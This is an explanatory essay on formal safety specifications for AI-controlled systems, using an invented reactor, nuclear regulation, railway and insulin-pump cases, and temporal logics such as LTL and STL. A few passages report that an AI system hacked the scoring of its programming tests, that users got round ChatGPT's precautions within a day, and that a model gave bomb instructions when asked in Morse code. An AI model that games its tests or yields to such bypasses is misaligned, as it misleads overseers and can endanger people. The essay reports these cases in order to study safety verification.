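# Formal safety specifications for AI-controlled systems, and where they are feasible

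## What a formal safety specification is

A formal safety specification states which behaviours of a system are acceptable, in a language with fixed mathematical meaning. Chip designers, aircraft engineers and some software developers already use them, because a computer can then do much of the checking. It is harder to say how far the practice extends to AI-controlled systems.

Suppose a small, invented reactor runs near 100% of its rated power, and an AI controller moves the rods that control the rate of the nuclear reaction. The controller can raise power by at most 2 percentage points a second. Instruments read the power every half second, and a shutdown takes one second to stop a rise. The owners' only requirement is that power never exceeds 110% of rated power. Unlike "run the reactor carefully", this is a requirement that anyone can check against a complete record of the reactor's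 power, and two people with opposite views on nuclear energy will reach the same answer.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Writing the limit down does not by itself guarantee that the system will stay within it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three things a guarantee needs: a safety specification; a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the surroundings can behave and which many engineers call an environment model; and a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification within that model. Researchers dispute how far the paper's programme can go, but its three-part structure is generally accepted in formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals in proofs about systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The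 verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to be checked, and returns a yes or a no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. For the invented reactor, this might be a list of half-second readings and rod movements that ends at 110.4%, which an engineer can replay. Some tools also attach a proof to a yes.

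The verdict depends heavily on the environment model. For the invented reactor, this model includes how fast power can rise and how long a shutdown takes, and a change to either figure can reverse the verdict. Suppose cold water entering the core could push power up by 20 points a second. Power would go from 100% to 110% between one reading and the next, and would keep climbing during the second a shutdown takes. The limit and the controller would be the same as before, but no controller could react in time.

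Such a model need not be exact. Engineers often prefer a sound overapproximation, a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show and possibly more. For example, "Power may rise at any rate up to 2 points a second" leaves out nearly all of reactor physics, but if the limit holds for every rise the model allows, it holds for every rise the real core can produce. The drawback is that the verifier may raise false alarms by reporting counterexamples that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these for a car in rush-hour traffic that this kind of verification becomes useless in practice.

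So the result is always conditional: if the surroundings behave as modelled, the system satisfies the property. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave this claim a compact form:

E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition on the world. S describes what the machine does with the signals at its boundary, and E collects the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from the other two by logic, with no further knowledge of the environment. In the invented reactor, R concerns power in the core. S concerns only meter readings and rod commands, and E has to connect them: the meter is accurate, the rods move on command. (Jackson reserved the word "specification" for S. In the AI literature a "safety specification" is usually closer to his R.)

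A landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows what can happen when E is wrong. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, so the Airbus A320's logic kept the thrust reversers locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed. The spoilers, panels on the wing that help to slow the aircraft, stayed locked until either that had happened or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft came down in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, banked to the right. Its left gear touched the runway nine seconds after its right. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994), in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, named the crew's decisions as the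 cause and the design of the braking logic as a further influence. The section *Reliability requirements* in the textbook *Software Engineering* notes that the software operated according to its specification. The assumption that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both main landing gears was false.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the invented reactor is modelled in half-second steps and ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.3% over an hour (7,200 steps) but practically zero over a year (about 63 million steps). The reactor might well run for that year without trouble, but the proof would no longer be a reason to expect it. To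 keep the bound at 99% for a year, ε would have to be below about 1.6 in ten billion.

### Safety and liveness

"Never exceeds 110%" belongs to a class of statements with an exact definition. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. A program has the property if all its runs lie in the set. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens, and the formal version turns on when a violation becomes visible:

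P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P.

If the invented reactor reaches 110.3% at seven seconds past two o'clock, the violation is complete at that moment and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. An example is "After each request for more power, the reactor eventually delivers it." Even if a year passes without the extra power, the property has not been violated, because the reactor could still deliver it.

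A requirement that something eventually happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. For example, "The shutdown finishes within ten seconds of the order" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because it has definitely been violated if ten seconds pass and the shutdown hasn't finished. This is convenient for engineers, who seldom want to allow an unlimited delay.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Power stays at or below 110% until the shutdown is complete, and the shutdown does complete", the part before the comma is a safety property and the part after it is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1986) explain in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that the two parts call for different arguments. Proving the safety part involves finding an invariant, a condition that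 holds at the start, remains true after every step and excludes the bad thing. Proving the liveness part involves showing that the system makes progress of a kind that cannot go on forever without reaching the goal.

A system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. In *Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of programs that must never enter a critical section (a stretch of code that only one may execute at a time) together. An algorithm that never lets any program enter meets this requirement. Similarly, a reactor that is never switched on never exceeds its 110% limit. A useful specification must therefore also require the system to provide some service, or be paired with a separate measure of performance.

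Writers on AI often use "safety" more loosely, so "safety specification" is a broader term than "safety property". Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, rather than in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. These could include requiring a system to be truthful or able to explain its actions. Their guarantees can also be probabilistic. "The chance of exceeding 110% in a given year is below one in a million" is a valid specification, but it is not a safety property, because no single run of the reactor could violate it.

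### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the difference between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). Verification compares a system with its specification, relative to a model of the environment, while validation compares the specification with what people need, which usually has no formal description of its own.

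The limit on the invented reactor is worth validating, because a real accident would have satisfied it. On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97% power when a fault in its secondary cooling circuit triggered an automatic shutdown. The shutdown took about one second, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. A relief valve then stuck open while the instruments indicated that it was closed. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency supply, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A reactor core keeps producing decay heat from radioactive fission products after the reaction stops. With too little water to carry that heat away, about half of the core melted, according to an earlier version of the NRC page.

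Reactor power started below 110%, and the reaction stopped within about a second. If the whole specification had been "power never exceeds 110%", it would have held throughout, and a verifier that returned yes would have been correct. The specification would have lacked a requirement for removing heat. A faster verifier or a more detailed proof would not have supplied that requirement, because identifying it takes people who know how a core can be damaged.

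### Rewards and test suites

Machine-learning engineers usually express what they want as a reward function, a score that the system is trained to maximise. Suppose the invented reactor's controller gets 1 point for each megawatt-hour and loses 50 points each time power passes 110%. An excursion above 110% that yields 60 extra megawatt-hours then raises the score by 10 points, so training will favour it. A larger penalty only increases the number of extra megawatt-hours needed for an excursion to raise the score. The reward function ranks behaviours, but the best-scoring one may still exceed the limit. Engineers can therefore combine a reward for output with a specification for the limit, which defines the acceptable behaviours without ranking them.

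The two forms overlap somewhat. Seshia and colleagues propose specification languages that return a number instead of yes or no, which would bring logic closer to the scores used in machine learning. Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as a special case of safety specifications, but exclude unbounded ones because they want specifications that can be completely satisfied, leaving a powerful optimiser no reason to keep optimising.

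The *Singapore Consensus* cites an AI system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work to pass the tests without solving the problems, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. The same failure can occur with a formal specification. A controller trained hard to maximise output within the 110% limit may violate a cooling requirement that nobody wrote down.

A test suite is a finite list of situations with a way of judging the result in each. It has an advantage over a proof because it gives direct evidence about the real system, often without an environment model. But it does not settle what happens in situations that are not on the list. If the invented reactor goes through ten thousand simulated changes in demand without an excursion, that does not show that the next change will be safe, unless there is an argument that the ten thousand cover the rest. Dalrymple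 and colleagues point out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

Statistics can extend test results to untested cases, within limits. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that an autonomous car that drives a million miles without an intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles in the same operating domain, meaning the same stated range of conditions. That evidence is limited, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Conditions also change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. For general-purpose AI, the *Singapore Consensus* judged in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. One of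 its examples is a model that readily gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after release.

Formal specifications can also be used in testing. A common industrial practice is to write the property formally and then search for violations in simulation, which Seshia and colleagues count as formal verification in a broad sense. The search can miss a violation, but the formal property gives everyone the same definition of one.

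### Why learned controllers make the question pressing

Seshia and colleagues observe that in most traditional uses of formal verification, the system is precisely known. It is a program in C or a circuit in a hardware description language. An engineer who wants to know what a conventional reactor controller should do at 106% power can find the line of code that handles high power, and often a comment or design document that gives the reason. A learned controller has no such line. Its network consists of numbers that training adjusted until the score was good, and nobody wrote down what each number is for. A description of its intended behaviour therefore has to come from outside the controller.

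Even that seems infeasible for some learned components. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes pedestrians from other objects in a camera image, and they doubt that anyone needs to write one. They recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. That requirement does not mention machine learning, just as the invented reactor's 110% limit does not mention how the controller works.

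The advice moves the difficulty to the environment model, which now has to cover whatever the vehicle may meet. It also works only if the harm has a measurable proxy, such as a distance or a power level. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in designing automatic controllers but becomes increasingly difficult as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where the harm may depend on facts about the user's life that no model contains. Cars, power plants with human operators, and software agents with access to other people's computers fall between the reactor and the chatbot in difficulty. For which of these systems can anyone supply a specification, an environment model and a verifier?

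## From hazards to numerical limits: the nuclear reactor

Engineers and regulators have supplied all three for nuclear reactors for decades, without AI in mind. They start with an outcome that nearly everyone finds unacceptable, a release of radioactive material, and work back from it to values that instruments can measure.

### Working back from a release

Almost all of a running reactor's radioactive material is in its fuel, and three barriers normally separate it from the public. The first is the cladding, the long, thin metal tubes that hold the uranium oxide fuel pellets. The second is the steel vessel and its pipes, which hold the water that flows past the tubes and carries away their heat. The third is the containment building, which surrounds the other two. "No release" therefore becomes a requirement on each barrier: the cladding must stay whole, the vessel and pipes must not burst,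 and the building must stay sealed.

No gauge can measure whether a cladding tube is intact, so engineers work out what would break each barrier. Too much pressure bursts a pipe, and too much heat makes cladding fail. If a tube gives off more heat than the water can absorb, a film of steam forms around it and insulates it, and the metal's temperature jumps. Engineers can therefore set limits on pressure, power and coolant temperature instead of requiring directly that the barriers stay intact. Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), which governs the technical specifications in a reactor's licence, calls these safety limits. If a plant exceeds one, its owner must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

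A plant that reacted only on reaching a safety limit would overshoot it. The rule therefore requires a second number, the setting at which an automatic device steps in, and the owner must choose it so that the device corrects the situation before the plant exceeds the safety limit. For the invented reactor this is simple arithmetic. Suppose an automatic shutdown begins on the first reading at or above the setting. At worst, one reading falls just short of the setting while power is rising at the full 2 points a second. Power is 1 point higher by the next reading, half a second later, and rises 2 points more during the second that the shutdown takes. The setting can therefore be no higher than 110 − 1 − 2 = 107%. More generally,

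T ≤ L − r(s + d) − e

where T is the setting, L the safety limit, r the fastest possible rise, s the time between readings, d the time the shutdown needs, and e the largest amount by which the meter can read low. A meter that might read 1 point low would bring the setting down to 106%.

Real plants have several such margins. Under the NRC's standard technical specifications, a typical Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water at about 2,235 pounds per square inch and shuts down automatically at 2,385. If the shutdown isn't enough, safety valves open at 2,485. The safety limit is 2,735, about 110% of the design pressure.

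The plant may operate only within a range below the shutdown setting. The bounds of this range, called the limiting conditions for operation, cover equipment as well as readings. A licence might require two working emergency pumps, for example. These conditions matter because the safety calculations assume them, so a calculation that starts with two working pumps doesn't cover a reactor with one. When a plant falls outside a condition, the owner has to shut it down or carry out a remedy that the licence allows, usually within a set number of hours. The rule also requires regular tests and inspections. In Jackson's notation, this is how the owner keeps E true.

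### Limits for an accident under way

A second rule, 10 CFR 50.46, supposes that prevention has failed. A pipe has broken, the reactor is losing its water, and emergency pumps have to keep the fuel cool. The owner must show by calculation that

- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C);
- oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the cladding's reaction with water or steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

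The rule adds two criteria without numbers. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

The numbers come from the chemistry of zirconium, the main metal in the cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing heat and explosive hydrogen gas. Oxygen also enters the metal and makes it brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold emergency water reaches them. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, explains that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the limits in 1973 to keep the pellets in separate rods that water could flow between. The Commission feared that swollen tubes would block the flow, or that loose pellets would fall into a heap. It thought the limits on temperature and oxidation should make the requirement of a coolable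 shape unnecessary, but kept that requirement as the basic objective.

Plant owners use a model of accidents to show that they meet the 2,200°F limit, so the NRC regulates the model too. Owners must consider breaks up to the complete severing of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. They must also assume that the plant loses outside power and suffers the worst single equipment failure at the same time. They may use a model with prescribed pessimistic assumptions, which is similar to a sound overapproximation, or a realistic model that accounts for its uncertainties. With a realistic model, they must show a high probability of staying within the limits, which the NRC takes to mean 95%.

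The rule also covers errors in these models. An owner who finds an error that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F must report it within 30 days. If the corrected figure exceeds a limit, the NRC treats the matter as an immediate safety concern, even though nothing in the plant has changed. AI developers who hope to rely on environment models would need a similar rule.

### Limits that research overtook

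Cladding that stays within both of the 1973 limits, 2,200°F and 17% oxidation, may still turn brittle in an accident. In research that began in 1997, the NRC found that cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal use, and that this hydrogen speeds up embrittlement during an accident. Finding this required experiments on cladding, because the owners only calculated whether their plants met the limits.

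In a 2006 test at Norway's Halden reactor, more than 40% of the fuel in a very heavily used piece of rod turned almost to powder, and a large amount escaped through a rupture in the cladding. Regulators did not know this could happen when they wrote the 1973 rule, and fuel at the time did not stay in reactors long enough for it to matter. Correcting the rule has been slow. NRC researchers recommended new cladding criteria in 2008, staff submitted a draft final rule in 2016, and the commissioners sent it back in 2024. In the meantime, the agency has relied on annual safety assessments.

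The July 2026 proposal addresses the problem again. It would keep the 2,200°F limit in 10 CFR 50.46 but offer owners a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.46a. The alternative requires limits that the NRC approves for each fuel design, rather than fixed figures for temperature, oxidation or hydrogen. These limits must address the ways cladding can degrade, keep the fuel coolable, prevent an explosive concentration of gas and provide long-term cooling. The familiar numbers would move into guidance, where 2,200°F would remain an acceptable upper limit for zirconium cladding, though a lower limit might be needed to keep the metal from becoming brittle. The designer of a new fuel could then justify different numbers without seeking an exemption.

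Owners who chose the alternative could also use a milder environment model. The proposal splits pipe breaks into two groups at a size that the NRC derived largely from expert estimates, starting from breaks expected about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. Today's assumptions would still apply to smaller breaks. For larger ones, owners could use a best estimate without allowing for its uncertainty, and would no longer have to assume a loss of outside power or an extra equipment failure. The core would still have to stay coolable, but a plant that narrowly passes today would pass more easily, and its owner might use the extra margin to run at higher power. In the notation of E, S ⊢ R, most of this relaxation is in E, so someone who compared only the old and new requirements would miss it.

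The July proposal's list of major provisions includes no change to 10 CFR 50.36. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the measures in a second proposal, from September, and they don't include a change to the rule either. The July proposal also relies on the rule, because owners who count on ordinary, non-safety equipment to handle the largest breaks would have to evaluate whether that equipment belongs in their technical specifications. Comments on the July proposal closed on 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for a final version to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

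The NRC is still proposing numerical limits. On the same day in July, it proposed to drop a long-standing principle of radiation protection, that doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable". Power Magazine reports that a graded framework with explicit numerical limits would replace it, partly because officials found the old principle open-ended and subjective. A verifier could easily check whether a dose is within a limit, but not whether it is as low as is "reasonably achievable". However, nobody would have to reduce a dose already within the limit, even if they could do so cheaply.

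The choice of which quantity to limit is also open to argument. A petition described in a Federal Register notice, mirrored on FR Tracker, asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with caps on the share of fuel rods that rupture, 1% for small breaks and 10% for large ones. It cited German practice. Rupture is a step closer to the release that the limits are meant to prevent, but it is harder to predict because the number of ruptured rods depends on the state of thousands of individual rods.

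### Checking the software that shuts a reactor down

A shutdown setting provides protection only if the equipment acts on it, and in many plants that equipment now runs on software. Some of the longest experience with formal checking comes from these systems.

Ontario's Darlington station, which started up around 1990, was the first in Canada to put its shutdown systems entirely under computer control. It has two of them, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The Canadian regulator doubted that testing alone could show the programs to be fit for use. On the advice of the software engineer David Parnas, it asked for a check against requirements written as tables. For the invented reactor, such a table might look like this:

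| Latest reading | Shutdown already ordered? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 107% | No | Keep running |
| Below 107% | Yes | Keep the shutdown order in force |
| 107% or above | Yes or no | Order shutdown |

Gaps are easier to find in a table like this than in a page of prose. A reviewer can confirm that every possible case falls in some row and that no case falls in two rows with different outputs. At Darlington, three teams worked by hand. One wrote tables from the requirements, another wrote tables of what the code actually computed, and a third compared the two sets. This verified that the programs matched the requirement tables, but not that those tables specified the right behavior.

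The check was slow, and the regulator withheld the licence for the roughly C$14 billion Darlington station until it was complete. Even then, the regulator considered the programs too hard to maintain and wanted them redesigned. The redesign used tables from the start, and engineers checked parts of it with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical software written partly by staff of a verification company, counts Darlington among the earliest cases in which a national regulator accepted mathematical proof in place of testing alone. Its short account does not distinguish the two stages. The first licence depended on laborious comparison by people, and the cheaper, more automatic method came later.

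VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, has used model checking to examine the control logic of nuclear plants since 2008. A model checker explores every sequence of states that a simplified model of the design allows. Typical properties to check are that high pressure on enough sensors always triggers a shutdown, and that a pump never receives "start" and "stop" together. VTT's analysts have found dozens of design faults, including needless activations, missing responses and contradictory commands. Many appear only with unusual timing, such as when an operator presses a button while an automatic signal is changing. Engineers had already reviewed much of this logic in the usual ways, so the findings are good evidence that model checking can find faults those reviews miss. However, the checks cover only the design, and a fault could still enter when software tools turn it into a running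 program.

Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the reactor manufacturer Framatome, where both work, guards against such faults in the system it sells for reactor protection and control. An engineer draws a diagram of boxes such as "add", "compare" or "delay", chosen from more than 100 standard types, and connects them with lines. A program translates the diagram into the programming language C. A second program, which shares no source code with the first, then reads both the diagram and the C code. It checks that

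- every box in the diagram has an exact counterpart in the code, and the code contains no others;
- every connection runs between the right boxes and carries the right type of signal;
- every box runs after the boxes that feed it.

A feedback loop would make the last check impossible, since each box in the loop would have to run before the others. The "delay" box solves this because the checker treats it as two parts, one of which passes on a value from the previous cycle.

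Next, a compiler called CompCert turns the C code into instructions for the processor. CompCert comes with a proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the program, and a proof checker re-examines that proof whenever someone builds the compiler from its source code. The proof does not quite cover the whole compiler. For example, CompCert relied on unproved code to expand commands that copy blocks of memory, and Framatome's diagrams produce long runs of such commands. Berard and Kreckel report a new, fully proved version of this step in a research offshoot of CompCert. They developed it to make the program faster, and it reduces the amount of unproved code that users must trust.

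Together, these checks give strong grounds for believing that the program does what the diagram specifies. VTT's model checking addresses whether the diagram itself is right, but neither approach addresses whether the sensors are accurate. The method also needs a diagram, which a learned controller doesn't have.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than it was at Darlington. O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, observe that formal methods have usually required rare and often expensive skills. They had a team of professional engineers use commercial tools on a published control problem set by the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. The team turned requirements in structured English into code that tools could verify automatically, and recorded the hours it took. This was a single exercise on a set problem, so it is modest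 evidence about the cost of using formal methods on a whole plant.

### Shutdown is not yet safety

Decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power just after a shutdown and still about half a percent a day later. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. A shut-down reactor is therefore safe only while something keeps removing this heat, which usually takes pumps, water and electricity. The specification needs another clause, for example that water covers the fuel at all times. Like the power limit, this is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but the plant must keep acting to maintain it long after the control rods have stopped the chain reaction.

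Operators at Three Mile Island could not directly check the clause "water covers the fuel" because the plant had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core, as the NRC's backgrounder on the accident explains. They inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, but that level was high even as the core lost water. The indicator for the stuck relief valve was also misleading, because it showed the electrical signal to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. A run-time guard using the same instruments would have received the same misleading readings. Writing the clause in logic would have helped only if it had prompted someone to ask which instrument measured the water covering the core.

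Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, had a different weakness. When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut off outside power, and diesel generators took over as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which the owner had assessed against a wave of 5.7 metres. Water flooded generators and electrical equipment, cooling failed, and three cores melted. Some batteries also flooded, so operators lost instrument readings. Having several generators offered little protection because they all depended on the same assumption about tsunami height.

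A proof that cooling would continue in a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres could have been valid. After the accident, the NRC asked US plants to re-examine their own assumptions about earthquakes, and it says the results changed noticeably at some sites. Its July proposal would therefore require each owner who adopts the new cooling rule to assess the risk of indirect pipe failures using the latest earthquake data for its site.

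### Six conditions

Despite these failures, reactors remain one of the best cases for formal safety specification, mostly because of six features. The list summarizes the evidence above, and no regulator uses it as a test.

1. Harm tied to a few measurable quantities. Pressure, temperature, power and water level go a long way towards describing whether the barriers will hold. Three Mile Island shows that the plant must actually measure them.
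2. Known dynamics. Physics limits how fast power and temperature can change, and experiments can test the models. The cladding research shows that even well-studied materials can behave unexpectedly.
3. A safe state reachable in time. Rods can stop the chain reaction in about a second. Removing decay heat takes far longer and needs working equipment.
4. An enforced operating domain. The licence states the conditions under which the safety calculations hold, and the owner must shut down or take a permitted remedy when the plant leaves them.
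5. Few unpredictable people or adversaries inside the domain. Fences, guards and training limit who can affect the reactor and how. The operators remain, and at Three Mile Island they cut back the emergency cooling.
6. An authority that settles what is unacceptable. The NRC decides which temperature is too high and which pipe break is too rare to need the strictest analysis.

The first and sixth conditions make it possible to write a specification that people will accept. The second, fourth and fifth are needed for a usable environment model. The third gives a run-time guard a useful action to take when the controller appears unreliable.

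None of them makes the authority's choices correct. The July 2026 proposal would raise the radiation dose criterion for control-room design from 5 rem to 10, and in some cases to as much as 25. A computer can check whether a design meets any of these limits equally well. Choosing among them means weighing operators' health against cost and flexibility, and the sixth condition requires only that someone has the authority to choose.

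Railway interlocking meets the conditions at least as well as a reactor does. An interlocking is the logic that sets signals and points so that two trains never receive conflicting routes. Its central quantities are simpler than a reactor's, since a section of track is either occupied or clear. Trains can brake to a stop and stay there, which is a safer state than a reactor's right after shutdown. Railways control who drives on their tracks, and national authorities approve the signalling rules. The weak points are physical. Leaf residue on the rails can lengthen braking distances and keep a detection circuit from registering a train, and people wander onto level crossings.

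Line 14 of the Paris Métro goes beyond interlocking because software also drives its trains. According to Malhotra and colleagues, the developers proved the logic before they wrote the code, and proof entirely replaced unit testing (the testing of small pieces of a program). The developers report that no faults have been found since the line opened in October 1998. Although this is their own account, a serious fault would have been hard to overlook in 28 years of daily service.

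Automated insulin delivery is a harder case. A sensor under the skin estimates a diabetic person's blood glucose, and a program adjusts an insulin pump. Doctors broadly agree that glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre is low and that below 54 it is dangerous, so the first and sixth conditions largely hold. However, the sensor lags behind the blood by several minutes, and the body's response to insulin varies between people and from day to day. Stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body, which can keep lowering glucose for hours, much as reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If the pump stays off too long, the lack of insulin becomes dangerous. The operating domain is a person's ordinary life, including meals, exercise and illness that may never be reported to the program.

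An engineer can prove correspondingly less about such a device. Malhotra and colleagues give the example of requiring an artificial pancreas to suspend insulin delivery under an unsafe glucose condition. This requirement concerns the machine's response to its own sensor, Jackson's S, and a proof of it can cover every possible reading. The patient cares that glucose never falls below 54, which is Jackson's R. That would hold only under assumptions about what the patient eats and does, which no manufacturer can enforce.

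## Writing a limit as a logical formula

The limits in a reactor's licence are written in English, and most of them concern when things happen as well as what happens. Engineers usually make such limits checkable by writing them in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

### Always, eventually, until

Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known of these, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977. An LTL formula, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain, combines simple statements that are true or false in each state of a run. For the invented reactor, each half-second reading gives one state, and "power is at most 110%" is one such statement. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". The operators for time are:

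| Formula | Read aloud | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G a | always a | a is true now and in every later state |
| F a | eventually a | a is true now or in some later state |
| X a | next a | a is true in the next state |
| a U b | a until b | b is true now or later, and a is true in every state before that |

If p is power as a percentage of rated power, the owners' limit becomes

G (p ≤ 110)

or "always, p is at most 110". The G matters. Without it, the formula constrains only the first state, so a run that starts at 100% and climbs to 150% satisfies it.

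The operator "until", written U, is stronger than it sounds because it requires the second condition to come true eventually. The formula ¬restart U inspected means that nobody restarts the reactor before an inspection and that an inspection eventually takes place. Owners who would accept a reactor that stays off forever without an inspection need "weak until", written W, which drops the second requirement.

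Deadlines are awkward in LTL. One second is two steps for the invented reactor, so "within 1 second" becomes "now, or next, or next but one", and a one-minute deadline takes 121 such terms. LTL also covers only the listed states, so power could pass 110% between two readings. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, deals with both problems. It compares real-valued signals with thresholds in continuous time, and gives each operator a time window. Let m be the latest power reading and r the rate at which power is changing. "Once a reading reaches 107%, power stops rising within 1 second" then becomes

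G (m ≥ 107 → F₀₋₁ (r ≤ 0))

The small numbers give the window in seconds. The formula means that whenever m is at least 107, r is at most 0 at some moment between 0 and 1 second later.

### How close a run comes to a violation

An STL formula also yields a number, called robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating it. For a simple comparison, *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) defines robustness as the signal's value minus the threshold, and counts a run as satisfying the formula when the result is above zero. For an upper limit, the subtraction is reversed, so the robustness of p ≤ 110 is 110 − p.

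An "always" formula takes the lowest score along the run, because one bad moment is enough for a violation, and an "eventually" formula takes the highest. Suppose power goes from 100% to 104%, peaks at 108.2% and falls back to 103%. Subtracting each value from the 110% limit gives scores of 10, 6, 1.8 and 7, so the run satisfies G (p ≤ 110) with a margin of 1.8 percentage points. A run that peaks at 110.4% scores −0.4 and violates the formula.

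Testers can use the score to look for violations. They take the run that scored 1.8, vary it slightly, keep whichever version scores lowest and repeat. But the score doesn't depend on duration, so a run that reaches 108.2% for an instant gets the same 1.8 as one that stays there for an hour.

A formula can also score well because its requirement never applied. The score of "if A then B" is the higher of B's score and the negative of A's score. If readings peak at 105.8%, the formula about stopping the rise scores at least 107 − 105.8 = 1.2, even though the shutdown was never tested.

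### Chances and comparisons between runs

An LTL or STL formula is true or false of a single run, so neither language can express "The chance of exceeding 110% in a given year is below one in a million." Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator P for this purpose:

P<0.000001 (F≤63,072,000 (p > 110))

This formula means that the probability of p exceeding 110 within the next 63,072,000 steps (one year of half-second steps) is below one in a million. Checking it also requires a richer environment model, one that assigns probabilities to rises in power. The assumption "power may rise at any rate up to 2 points a second" is enough to check G (p ≤ 110), but it doesn't include those probabilities.

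Stating a requirement as a probability can expose a choice that the English wording left open. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One required the robot to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". After consulting an expert on the robot, they wrote this as a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten would meet the requirement, and anyone who thinks that rate is too high can now object to it.

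Other requirements compare runs with each other. Suppose the owners of the invented reactor want the price of electricity to have no influence on the control rods. In one run the price is high and the controller holds power at 106%. In another, the readings have been the same but the price is low, and the controller lowers the rods. Both runs respect every limit, and the influence of the price shows only when someone puts them side by side. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Languages for hyperproperties can name several runs in one formula. If c is the command to the rods, the owners could write

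∀A ∀B: (c(A) = c(B)) W (m(A) ≠ m(B))

or "for every run A and every run B, the commands are equal unless and until the readings differ".

### Formulas that permit too much

The formula for stopping the rise within a second looks like a faithful translation, but it lets the reactor pass 110%. F₀₋₁ requires only one moment at which power is not rising. Suppose that after a reading of 107%, power rises at 2 points a second for 0.9 seconds, holds level for 0.1 seconds, and repeats the pattern. A level moment always comes within the next second, so the formula holds, yet power is at 110.6% after 1.9 seconds. The owners meant that power should stop rising and not start again. One repair is

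G (m ≥ 107 → G₁₋₆₀ (r ≤ 0))

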